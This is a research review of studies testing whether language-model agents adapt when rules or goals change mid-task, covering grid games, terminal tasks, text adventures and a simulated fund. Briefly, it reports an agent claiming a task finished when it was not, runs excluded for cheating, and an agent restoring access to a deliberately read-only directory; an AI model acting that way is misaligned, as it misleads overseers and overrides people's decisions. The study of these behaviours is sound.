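But models can fail even when they expect a switch. De Langis and colleagues also told their models that the rule would change and gave an example of each rule, yet the models still performed poorly. They varied the number of trials per rule between 10 and 15, so a model could not predict the switch by counting.

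Hao and colleagues disguised the card-sorting test as a task in which the model sorts alien planetary systems by type of orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The models again did well with reasoning and badly without it, so they were not just repeating remembered answers about coloured shapes. However, a model could still recognise the test's structure, because the disguised version keeps the three features, the right-or-wrong feedback and the rule switch after ten right answers.

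With the blicket task, there is less risk that a model will recognise the test and therefore expect the rule to change. The task is also well known, but its rule stays the same in the standard version, so a model that recognised it would have reason not to expect a change. The description that Alderete and colleagues gave their agents does not mention a change either.

Ye's office tasks do not resemble a psychology test. The copies in which B keeps working would expose an agent that switches tools just because it expects a change. Ye also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, and found them in none of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 35,095 passages and in 37 of MiMo-V2.5's 44,240. Ye does not report these figures for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

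## Grid worlds and task environments that change during play

In card sorting and Ye's office tasks, an agent that works out the new rule can usually follow it immediately. Three studies from 2026 use longer tasks, where an agent may also have to explore and plan before it can use what it has learned. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) makes a player's moves less reliable partway through a grid game. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes which facts should guide a series of decisions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses computer tasks and a method called AGNI, which removes a condition that an earlier successful run relied on.

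| Test | What changes | When | What the agent is told | Does the goal change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Game | Hazards, the player's position, the reliability and cost of actions | Hazards at any step, the rest at fixed steps | The world may change | No |
| AdaExploreBench | Which facts matter, and in which direction | After the fifth, sixth or seventh of 12 batches | The rule may change, but not when | No, but the best answer to a given case may |
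| AGNI | One condition behind an earlier success | Before the run starts | Nothing | No |

The last column matters most for this subject. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026), which presents a method for keeping an agent's memory up to date, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In explicit drift, an action has a different visible result, as when a route becomes blocked. In implicit drift, the visible result may stay the same but its value changes, as when a reward becomes a penalty. Either kind can be silent. Explicit drift alters *T* in the earlier notation, while implicit drift comes closer to altering *W*. An agent that checks only whether its actions still have their usual effects could miss implicit drift, so Yin and Du also count rewards, scores and users' responses as evidence that a memory is out of date.

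### A player whose moves become less reliable

In the Grid Game, the player has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees only the 5×5 area around it, and some of what it sees may be wrong. Looking further, revealing hidden cells and interacting with objects all use energy.

Some tiles follow a rule that the player has to discover. If the player interacts with one while its energy is high, the tile has a 50% chance of producing a key fragment. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. Otherwise it becomes empty. The default map contains only two key fragments, so the player has to get the third from one of these tiles or from a hidden cell, both of which require some luck.

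Hazards can spread at every step. Every 25 steps, a "weather" variable may change how reliable actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game moves the player to a fixed landing tile. From step 100 onward, the drift event makes the player's moves fail more often and makes looking around use more energy, although the map looks the same.

The prompt includes a warning that the world may change, but no warning that the player's own abilities may change. A log records notable events, including environment shifts and failed moves. The win condition never changes.

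Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested five models on 50 random maps of each size. The step counts below are averages over the games each model won.

| Model | 6×6: won | Steps | 8×8: won | Steps | 10×10: won | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 35 | 40% | 51 | 26% | 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 23 | 22% | 32 | 30% | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 43 | 28% | 37 | 38% | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 31 | 42% | 55 | 32% | 53 |
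| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 110 | 0% | – | 0% | – |

The researchers did not compare scores with and without the drift event. They varied noise, hidden cells, spreading hazards and forced moves one at a time, but not drift. Drift is also not one of the nine features in their statistical model of wins and losses.

The step counts suggest that drift had little effect on these results. Apart from Qwen3's single win, the averages range from 23 to 85 steps, so most winning games probably ended before step 100. Players still in the game at that point were usually already struggling for other reasons.

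Drift of this kind is also hard to notice. If the chance of a failed move rises from 5% to 20%, the player still has about a one in ten chance of making its next ten moves without a failure (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A player that notices the change might have little to do differently, since the best response to an unreliable move is often to try it again.

The GPT and Gemini models did most of their looking and measuring in the first few steps, then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini spent the most effort gathering information early, and its wins were the shortest on every map size. Qwen3 hardly looked around. It interacted with whatever was in front of it, used up most of its energy early, and kept interacting even after it had all three fragments and only needed to reach the door.

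Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take GPT-5 mini's short games as a sign that it had partly inferred an unstated goal of saving steps. But the averages leave out lost games, so a model that wins only on easy maps will also look efficient. The prompt also says that actions have costs, which strongly hints at the goal.

Some disruptions seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment moved it to the landing tile every ten steps, perhaps because this gave it free exploration. But these tests used only five games per setting, so a single game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points.

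The published results don't show whether players failed to notice changes, misunderstood them or planned badly. The action profiles can't settle this, because players would mostly keep walking whether or not they had noticed the drift.

### When a factor changes direction

In AdaExploreBench, agents must state what they think the rule is, which makes their mistakes easier to locate. In each of the 256 episodes, the agent takes a role such as production planner. It sees a series of cases, each described by eight numbers, and for each case it chooses one of four actions ordered from mildest to strongest. Only three of the numbers, called the factors, affect which action is best, and the agent has to find them.

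An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see how much each action would earn. At some point the rule silently changes in two ways. One factor stops mattering and another number replaces it. A second factor reverses, so high values that used to require a stronger action now require a weaker one, or vice versa.

The agent is told throughout to earn as much as possible, but the drift changes what earns a reward, so this test is closer to card sorting than to the Grid Game. The researchers chose the later cases so that the old and new rules have different best actions about half the time. An agent that keeps using the old rule will therefore still get many answers right.

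They also asked each agent, just before the drift and again at the end, which factors mattered and in which direction. In the table, 0% accuracy means no better than random choice and 100% means perfect. The replacement column gives the share of changes found, counting the dropped factor and the new one separately.

| Model | Accuracy | Replacements found | Reversals found | Same answer before and after |
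|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 74% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 58% | 22% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53% | 49% | 20% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 38% | 32% | 6% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 13% | 2% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 15% | 2% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12% | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 7% | 6% | 33% |

Every model found replacements more often than reversals. In 17.7% of all episodes, the agent identified both parts of the replacement but missed the reversal. The opposite happened in 4.1% of episodes, and agents caught both changes in 6.8%. Agents that fully identified the replacement therefore missed the reversal about 72% of the time (17.7 out of 24.5).

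The arithmetic of the rule helps explain this. In the simplest of the benchmark's four types of rule, the agent should act more strongly when a weighted sum of the factors is higher:

*e* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃.

Here each *x* is a factor rescaled to run from −1 to 1, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. Replacing a factor sets one weight to zero and gives a weight to a number that had none. An agent can detect this by varying each number and checking whether the rewards change. Reversing a factor changes only the sign of its weight, so an agent that checks only which numbers affect the rewards will miss the change.

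Scoring is also stricter for reversals. An agent gets credit only if it gives the factor's direction correctly both before and after the drift, whereas each part of a replacement needs only one direction. Many agents didn't know the old rule. Just before the drift, agents named exactly the right three factors in only 24% of assessments.

Wang and colleagues suggest that agents hold on to outdated interpretations. Agents may also be relying on common sense, because the prompts used to generate the benchmark set each factor's initial direction according to its ordinary meaning, then invent an event that would reverse it. The agent is never told about the event. The old direction is therefore both the one that has worked so far and the one the words suggest, which makes perseveration hard to distinguish from semantic inertia. Starting half the episodes with the unusual direction would help separate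 them.

The researchers' case study shows how an agent can collect evidence of a reversal and still miss it. GPT-6 Sol is scheduling production. Before the drift, it correctly reports that it should act more strongly when more labour hours remain or the machine is expected to take longer to recover, and less strongly when the production line's output rises. After batch seven, a forecast of machine downtime replaces the recovery time, and rising output now calls for stronger action.

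GPT-6 Sol then tries two probes that differ only in the output trend, which it sets first to −1 and then to +1.

| Output trend | Action 0 (mildest) | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.26 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| +1 | −0.30 | 0.51 | 0.12 | −0.33 |

As output rises, action 2 becomes more rewarding and actions 0 and 1 less so. That points to the new direction. The benchmark's reward formula makes the size of the effect clear. If *s* is the strength of action that a case calls for, from −1 to 1, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the rewards for actions 1 and 2, then

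*s* = ⅛ ln[(3*u*₂ + 1) / (3*u*₁ + 1)].

This gives *s* = −0.17 for the first probe and −0.08 for the second. The shift is real but small, and action 1 remains the best for both. The trend can range from −16 to 16. If the effect stayed about as steep, probes at the two ends would have differed by about 1.5, which would almost certainly have changed the best action.

In one case in the next batch, output is falling quickly, with a trend of −10.63. GPT-6 Sol chooses the strongest action, which fits the old direction, and earns −0.33, while action 1 would have earned 0.50. At the end of the episode, the model names all three new factors correctly but still gives the old direction for output. It had evidently noticed a change and run a relevant test, but it failed to work out the new rule.

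The case also fits the researchers' broader finding that the choice of probes matters more than their number. Average accuracy across the seven models tested did not improve when the researchers required agents to probe before every batch, but it rose by 10 points when they left finished cases in the agent's context instead of deleting them.

Required probing also helped two models recognise more changes, but their decisions improved little or not at all. Qwen3.8 27B's score for recognising changes rose from 26% to 39%, while its accuracy rose only from 38% to 39%. GPT-6 Sol recognised slightly more of the changes, but its accuracy fell by eight points. Longer contexts full of probe results may have made the decisions harder.

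For the six models that had learned something before the drift, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, these models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier accuracy. Across seven models, overall accuracy averaged about five points higher without drift. The difference was 15 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and less than one point for GPT-6 Sol. Wang and colleagues say GPT-6 Sol was already near its ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with its lasting fall in accuracy after the drift.

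In 36% of episodes, agents gave exactly the same answer before and after the drift. Some may have missed the change, but others may have seen their rewards fall and found no better explanation than the old rule, so it is unclear how many agents failed to notice the drift.

### When only the method should change

AGNI covers work in a computer terminal, where an agent types commands to process files, repair software or start servers. Singh and colleagues wanted changes that would matter to an agent's actual strategy. Their procedure works backwards from success:

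1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. The task goes forward if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model lists what those attempts took for granted, such as being able to write to a certain directory.
3. It alters the environment so that one assumption no longer holds. The instructions and the test for success stay the same.
4. The altered task is kept only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 can still succeed in at least one of eight new attempts.

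Further checks reject tasks where a successful run did not adapt to the change, or where any run tried to cheat.

In one task, the agent has to start a server and use it to register a statistical model. In successful runs, the agent started the server with `nohup`, a command that keeps a program running in the background. In the altered version, a script also named `nohup` blocks the server. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, identified `nohup` as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another, it kept trying commands that used `nohup` and never got the server working.

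The alteration is in place from the start, so the agent hasn't seen the old method work in that run. Its first attempt to use `nohup` is a reasonable default, presumably learned in training. The agent is perseverating only if it tries `nohup` again after seeing it fail.

Across seven models, average success fell from 84% on the original tasks to 53% on the altered versions in the first set, from 64% to 38% in the second, and from 56% to 40% in the third. Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. In the first set, GPT-5.4-mini completed more of the original tasks than DeepSeek V4 Flash (95% versus 89%) but fewer of the altered ones (62% versus 74%).

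The researchers selected tasks to cover a range of difficulties, so the average drops do not estimate how often such changes would defeat agents in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 also has an advantage because the researchers altered only tasks that it had solved at least once.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 read the record of each run and mark how far the agent got, to find out where runs went wrong. The table compares two models on the first set of tasks.

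| Share of runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the original task | 97% | 72% |
| Used the altered part of the environment | 99% | 97% |
| Recognised that something was wrong | 81% | 80% |
| Found the cause | 79% | 55% |
| Found a method that worked | 78% | 47% |
| Completed the altered task | 75% | 36% |

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 recognised a problem equally often, but Grok 4.20 was much less likely to find the cause. It also retried a failed approach in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, its next step was another retry 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

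Singh and colleagues conclude that agents often see evidence of the change without diagnosing it. That explains the difference between these two models well, but it explains less about GPT-5.5's failures, most of which seem to come before diagnosis. GPT-5.5 did not recognise the problem in about 19% of runs, but when it did, it nearly always found the cause. Since GPT-5.5 also judged the runs, small differences between stages deserve some caution.

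When the researchers described the change in the instructions, without saying how to deal with it, the agents recovered an average of 72% of the success they had lost. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in noticing the change and working out what it was. The 28% they did not recover suggests that planning or carrying out a new method was hard even when they knew what had changed.

An agent can also diagnose a change correctly and then stop too soon. One task asks it to restore missing edits to a website, including an updated biography. In the altered version, the version-control program Git automatically reuses an earlier decision to keep the old biography and marks the conflict as resolved. Kimi 2.6 noticed in two runs that Git had kept the old text. In one run it retrieved the new biography. In the other it accepted Git's "resolved" status and reported that it had finished, although the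 new biography was still missing.

After training on unaltered terminal tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 36% to 57% on the original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on the altered ones. When altered tasks made up half of the training set, it reached 28% to 30% on altered tasks it had not seen. Prompting and training it to label each command by purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised this to 38%.

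Rewarding the labelled adaptive behaviour itself did little more to improve success. With one such reward, the model checked its work after its last change in 87% of runs, up from 49%, but its success rate stayed at 38%.

In all of these tasks, the agent should abandon its method and keep its goal, so holding firmly to the goal can only help. Doing so could hurt after the win condition changes. If someone silently replaced FLAG IS WIN, such an agent might reach the flag, find that it had not won, and look for a fault in its route or controls. AGNI rewards revising the method in this way, but here the agent would need to revise its goal.

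Outside a test, an agent also has to decide whether a change is an obstacle to work around or a deliberate restriction to respect. Singh and colleagues give restoring write access to a read-only directory as an example of successful adaptation. That is reasonable within AGNI, where every change is an obstacle to the task. In an office, someone may have made the directory read-only on purpose, and an agent that restored access would be wrongly overriding that decision.

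## Text adventures with altered rules and quests

A text adventure is a game played entirely in text, in which the player types commands such as "take lamp" and the game describes what happened. In the computer tasks that Singh and colleagues altered, the agent had to change its method but keep its goal. Text adventures make it easy to build the opposite test, in which the goal changes, because some of them store the goal separately from the rest of the world. However, no published study seems to have tested current models by replacing a text adventure's quest partway through an episode. Existing studies test related abilities, such as returning to a main quest after a detour or discovering an unstated win condition.

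### How a text adventure represents success

TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures, has the clearest definition of winning. Each game keeps a hidden list of every fact that is currently true (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, *TextWorld*, 2018). If an apple is in an open fridge in the kitchen, the list includes in(apple, fridge) and open(fridge). The player sees only a description of the current room and a reply to each command.

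A command removes some facts and adds others. "Take apple from fridge" works if the player is in the same room as the fridge, the fridge is open and the apple is inside. It removes in(apple, fridge) and adds in(apple, inventory), which means the player is carrying the apple.

A quest has a set of winning conditions, which are facts that must all be true at once. If *C* is this set and each state *s* is a list of facts, the winning states are

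*W* = {*s* : *C* ⊆ *s*}.

For the quest "get the apple", *C* contains only the fact in(apple, inventory), and the player wins with any sequence of actions that makes it true. Replacing *C* changes the win condition without changing how objects behave (*W* but not *T* in the earlier notation).

The instructions are separate from the winning conditions, so an experimenter can change either or both. The instructions can describe every step of the quest, describe only the last step, or leave the player to work out the goal.

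### Swapping the quest half-way

Suppose a game begins in a hall with a lamp on a table. A study to the east contains an open chest, and a garden to the west has a closed gate. The quest is to put the lamp in the chest, so *C* is {in(lamp, chest)}. As soon as the agent takes the lamp, the experimenter changes the quest to "leave the lamp on the table and open the gate", and *C* becomes {on(lamp, table), open(gate)}.

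| The agent's next commands | Likely explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put lamp on table, go west, open gate | It is pursuing the new quest | Wins |
| Go east, put lamp in chest | It is still pursuing the old quest | Nothing happens |
| Go west, open gate, still carrying the lamp | It has taken in only half of the new quest | Wins only after returning the lamp |

The new quest requires the agent to leave the lamp out of the chest because otherwise it could put the lamp there first, then open the gate and win without giving up the old goal. Even with this requirement, an agent could finish the old quest, take the lamp out again and still win, so the experimenter should check its first command after the change.

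The experimenter could announce the change in the narration, with a line such as "A voice calls: leave the lamp on the table and open the gate." An agent might ignore this line out of habit, or because developers train models to distrust instructions in the material they are working on. The original quest may have come from a more trusted source. Putting the new quest in the same place as the old one would avoid this problem.

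If the change is silent, the agent puts the lamp in the chest and the game continues. The agent can tell that something is wrong but has almost no way to work out that it should open a gate. TextWorld's optional score would help, because it rises when a command shortens the remaining plan for winning and falls when a command lengthens it. After the swap, the plan has three commands. Going east would add a fourth, because the agent would have to come back, so the score would fall at once. The test would then resemble card sorting, where the player gets feedback after each move but isn't told the new rule.

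The standard TextWorld interface allows only one winning state per game. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) gets around this by generating a separate copy of the same world for each task. Because TextWorld games are deterministic, an experimenter could send every command to two such copies and change which copy's winning state counts.

### The closest existing experiments

ALFWorld, a set of household tasks built on TextWorld, defines its goals in a similar way. For example, *NeSyPr* (2025) prints a goal that is met when a hot egg is in a garbage can. *RLAnything* (2026) has a language model change two words in such goals to make training tasks easier or harder. Creating a new quest this way takes little work, but the changes are not meant to interrupt an agent that is already pursuing the old goal.

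Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, altered the ALFWorld environment by moving objects, changing the conditions that actions require and adding distracting objects. As in Singh and colleagues' tasks, the changes were made before the episode began, and the goal stayed the same. Success fell substantially for a model trained only to complete tasks, and less for one also trained to explore.

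In failed runs on unaltered tasks, the model trained only on tasks repeated actions at a rate of 63% and recovered from errors at a rate of 0%. With exploration training, the rates were 25% and 20%. Rewarding an agent only for success may therefore encourage repetition that would hurt it after a rule change.

Other work keeps the goal fixed. *EvoTest* (2025) has agents replay the same game from Jericho, a collection of human-written text adventures, and try to raise their score each time. Outside text adventures, *DeRail* (2026) replaces an instruction while a simulated robot is carrying it out.

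### Asking a model for its current goal

An experimenter could also ask the agent for its goal before and after a swap, but the answers may be poor. In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a correct walkthrough of Zork, a 1970s adventure in which the player collects treasure underground. Over 70 steps, they repeatedly asked for the next goal and judged only 17 answers to be good.

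Most of the other answers named the next action, whereas Tsai and colleagues wanted a broader purpose, such as exploring the house. In the living room, for instance, ChatGPT answered that the next goal was to examine a sword and perhaps get the lantern. One of the better answers, given outside the house, was to find a way in.

The wording may have caused some of these failures, since "What is the next goal you want to achieve?" is easy to read as a question about the next step. ChatGPT was also commenting on someone else's moves, so its answers could not show whether a goal guided its own play. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but the question is still ambiguous. If an agent in the lamp example answered "go west", it would be hard to tell whether it knew about the gate.

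### Returning to the main quest

Longer games give an agent several goals at once. In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had language models write the places, characters, rules and quests of new text games, starting from a game written by people. Each game has a main quest whose stages the player must complete in order, and most have side quests available at any time.

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for six of these games, with up to 500 steps per run. GPT-5 with its whole history in context did best of the four agents they compared across all six. It completed all 17 main stages of *Mark* in 192 steps, but only 3 of 24 stages in *Remnant* and 2 of 21 in *Robot Kingdom*. Its average completion rate was 47.7%, compared with 24.1% when GPT-5 had only its most recent steps in context. Much stronger models have been released since these runs. In a further test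 on *Remnant*, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5 but still worse than people.

The researchers read the runs and found that agents could usually carry out an immediate subgoal but often failed to return to the main objective afterwards. They also saw little reasoning about when to switch goals. The number of completed stages cannot confirm this explanation, because an agent can also get stuck when it lacks materials or keeps losing fights.

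The researchers turned off side quests in *Mark* so that weaker models would not have to switch goals. They also gave it simpler main quests, simpler crafting and weaker enemies, and any of these changes could explain why GPT-5 finished it. Running *Remnant* with and without side quests would test their effect more fairly than comparing the two games.

Some agents also kept trying to enter places that the game closes off during a fight, despite repeated error messages. Even agents with the whole history in context, including those messages, did this. The behavior fits the definition of perseveration, although the rule blocking them had not changed.

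The games do contain one kind of unannounced change. Enemies become stronger between midnight and 1 a.m. and weaker between noon and 1 p.m., and the player has to infer this from experience. Each step takes ten minutes of game time, so a 500-step run covers about three and a half days and includes the midnight hour only three or four times. This gives an agent few chances to notice the pattern, and the quest score does not measure whether it did.

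In *AgentOdyssey*, new goals either add to the old ones or begin after the old ones are complete. They never cancel a goal that the agent is still pursuing. An agent that always went back to its unfinished main quest would do well in these games, but in the lamp example it would go straight to the chest.

### Hidden rules that contradict common sense

In *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues tested whether agents can learn unfamiliar rules by playing the same game several times. They designed 20 text games, some with rules that contradict what players would expect. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. The agent knows its goal and the available actions, but has to discover the rules from the results of its actions.

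Each agent played five episodes of most games and ten episodes of each of the five hardest, and repeated the whole sequence three times. The table shows scores as a percentage of a reference score for each game, which is the best possible score where the researchers could establish it. "Gain" is the difference in score between early and late episodes.

| Player | Best episode | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
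| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Top person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Li and colleagues stress that the top human players outscored every agent. But they picked the top player in each game from 21 to 30 people after seeing the scores, whereas each model's score is an average over three attempts. Ten of the eleven models beat the average person. The models could also write and run code, which people were not allowed to do.

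Ten of the games change the visible situation from one episode to the next but keep the same rules. In *Poisoner*, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes, although the king had rejected some dishes in that position. Kimi K3 instead compared the accepted dishes, worked out that sourness made no difference, and then tested saltiness. GPT-5 Mini's choice resembles the memorised FLAG IS WIN because it repeats an accidental feature of earlier successes.

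Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when these games stayed identical and by 2.2 when the situation changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5. Stronger models did not always lose less of their improvement, but some models clearly applied the rule to new situations better than others.

Agents also drew lasting conclusions from very little evidence. In *GemForge*, the player combines gems to make more valuable ones. After one failed combination, Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when 791 were possible. In another run, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each episode responded to a single failure by banning combinations the agent had never tried. Such a ban could keep an agent from ever discovering that the rules had changed.

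People seemed less prone to this. After a worse episode, the top three players in each game set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), compared with 52 out of 238 (22%) for agents using Opus 5. With so few human cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rules never change, so an agent that learns to steal lunches never has to unlearn it. The games also have no matching versions with ordinary rules, so their results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from semantic inertia. Reversing one rule after the fifth episode would test perseveration directly, and a version that starts with the reversed rule would show how hard that rule is for an agent that hasn't learned the original.

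### Discovering the win condition

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) also hides the win condition. Its 70 games, released in August 2026, show the player a short string of characters, and each action is a single character. The player knows only that certain states complete a level. Many games include a practice mode for experiments that do not count towards the step limit.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 and the small open model Qwen 3.6 27B won one. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, but not necessarily the same person each time.

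The researchers then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and win condition, without strategy advice, and it won 69 games. Planning and carrying out the moves had therefore not been the main obstacle, which makes these games better than most Baba Is You levels for studying how an agent works out an objective. But the description covered both how things behave and what counts as winning, so the experiment does not show which of these Gemini had failed to discover. Repeating it with only the rules or only the win condition described would show this.

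One of the public games comes close to changing its own win condition. The player has to reach several goals in order, and stepping over an underscore reverses that order. If the order were *a*, *b*, *c*, a player who stepped over an underscore at the start would have to begin with *c*. An agent that had learned the original order would have to notice the reversal and adapt. Battleday and colleagues count whether an agent wins the whole game, so a loss could mean either that the agent failed to adapt or that it never worked out the goals.

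### Remembered walkthroughs

Swapping the quest in a famous game would add another difficulty. Walkthroughs of Zork have been available for decades, so a model may have learned a sequence of moves that completes the original quest. If it kept following that sequence after the swap, the habit could come from training rather than from anything that had worked in the current episode.

Models have often misremembered such games. When Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a walkthrough of Zork, it said the mailbox contained a brass lantern, but the mailbox contains only a leaflet. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test on graphical adventure games, GPT-4o had the knowledge to handle one situation but did not apply it during play. A false or half-remembered solution can still mislead a model, as one did in the original Baba Is You.

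Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 on Zork. None scored more than about 75 of the 350 points. In a maze of identical passages, Claude recalled that the maze had a specific solution but then planned to explore it by dropping objects as markers. Gerrits considers the markers redundant because the chat already records the route. But they are a sensible and traditional technique, since the rooms look alike and reversing direction does not always lead back in these games. In one run, though, this habit led Claude to drop its lantern, which the game requires, and it later reached a dark area without a light.

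Scores alone do not show whether a model has memorised a human-written adventure. In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suspected that their models had seen some of the games in training, yet the best agent averaged only 13.4% on the Jericho games, compared with 100% on a set of TextWorld cooking games. The Jericho games are much longer, and even a perfect walkthrough would have earned only 57% within the 100-step limit.

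New games have no published walkthrough that a model could have learned in training. Battleday and colleagues keep 49 of their 70 games private. Zhang and colleagues quiz models about each generated game before play and discard any game the models already know too much about. GPT-5 answered 36.5% of the questions about *Remnant* correctly before playing and 71.3% afterwards, so it learned a good deal from the game.

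Agents can bring old expectations to a new game, because keys usually open doors and treasure usually belongs in chests. TextWorld can help measure this effect by replacing ordinary names with labels, so that an instruction becomes something like "put snack3 on stand0". An experimenter could change the quest partway through a game involving a lamp and a chest, then repeat the test with two meaningless labels in place of those names. If agents returned to the old quest equally often in both versions, the meaning of the words would probably not be the cause.

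## Replacing the stated goal part-way through

The quest swap in the lamp example has a precedent in agents that are not language models. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained to play a very large range of small games in XLand, a simulated 3D world. In one test, the researchers replaced the agent's goal in the middle of an episode. Later studies did something similar with language models that manage investments or serve customers, although in some of them the change was less open than it sounds.

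### An agent with its memory wiped

A goal in XLand describes a state of the world, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow pyramid. At every step, the agent receives a first-person image of the world and, as a separate input, its goal. It earns a reward for each step on which the goal holds, but the reward is used only for training. The agent never observes the reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

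During training, the goal never changed within an episode. For the test, Stooke and colleagues took 500 tasks whose goals had a single condition and lengthened the episodes from the normal 900 steps to 1,350. The agent pursued one goal for the first 450 steps, which did not count, and then received a different goal for the remaining 900. Any other players stood still.

The researchers also ran a copy of the agent whose internal memory they wiped at the switch, so that it started on the new goal as if the episode had just begun. It scored almost exactly the same as the agent that kept its memory.

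A copy of the agent with its memory of the first phase wiped is a good control because the agent's score after the switch is hard to interpret alone. Suppose the agent satisfies its new goal on 60% of the remaining steps. It might still be pursuing the old goal, or the new one might be hard to reach. If the wiped copy also scores 60%, remembering the first phase has not lowered the agent's score overall. If the wiped copy scores 80%, the 20-point gap must come from something the agent carried over, since both copies have the same goal, training and time left.

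Even if the two copies tie, habit may have slightly hurt the one that kept its memory. That copy may remember where the yellow pyramid is from exploring the room earlier, and this advantage could cancel out the loss. Wiping the memory also leaves the effects of training in place, so if training had given the agent a general tendency to head for purple spheres, both copies would have it and the comparison would not show it.

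XLand also made the switch easy to follow. The new goal replaced the old one in the input, so the agent didn't have to notice an announcement or work out which of two goals was current. The agent never sees rewards, so it had also never seen the old goal rewarded. A switch is harder for a language model because its old instructions, and everything it did to follow them, usually stay in its context.

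### A fund manager with two goals

In *Technical Report* (May 2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. At each step, which represented one quarter, the model received prices and news and used tools to buy and sell stocks. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, one suited to making a profit and one to keeping emissions low.

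The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation) named low emissions as the main goal, but told the model to maximise profit first, until the fund had passed a certain size, such as $5 billion. The model therefore had advance notice of the change, but had to detect when it was due by checking the fund's size with a tool. The researchers fixed the step at which the fund would reach the threshold, whatever the model bought, and made sure that the model finished the first phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in profit stocks. They then scored the next ten steps.

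Goal drift is their name for a departure from the assigned goal. They measured it in two ways, both against a baseline run in which the model had only the emissions goal and started with no stocks:

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test),

drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline).

Here φ is the share of the available money the model puts into low-emission stocks, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in profit stocks. A negative result counts as 0. If a model puts 80% of its money into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% after the switch, its drift through action is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If profit stocks make up 5% of its final portfolio in the baseline and 35% after the switch, its drift through inaction is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3.

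The baseline partly serves the same purpose as XLand's wiped copy, but it is a weaker control because the baseline model starts with an empty portfolio, while the tested model has to get rid of one full of the wrong stocks.

All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift through action in 240 runs and only slight drift through inaction after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks after the switch but kept many of the old ones, although the prompt included an instruction to sell them. It followed only part of the new goal, like the player in the lamp example who opens the gate while still carrying the lamp.

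Some of the effect of a longer first phase may be simple arithmetic. A model might never sell anything but put all its new money into the right stocks. If every step brings the same amount of money and prices stay level, then ten steps after a 16-step first phase, the old stocks make up 16/26 of its portfolio, or 62%. Ten steps after a 64-step first phase, they make up 64/74, or 86%. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, yet its drift through inaction is much higher in the second. Drift through action doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that a long first phase strengthens a habit.

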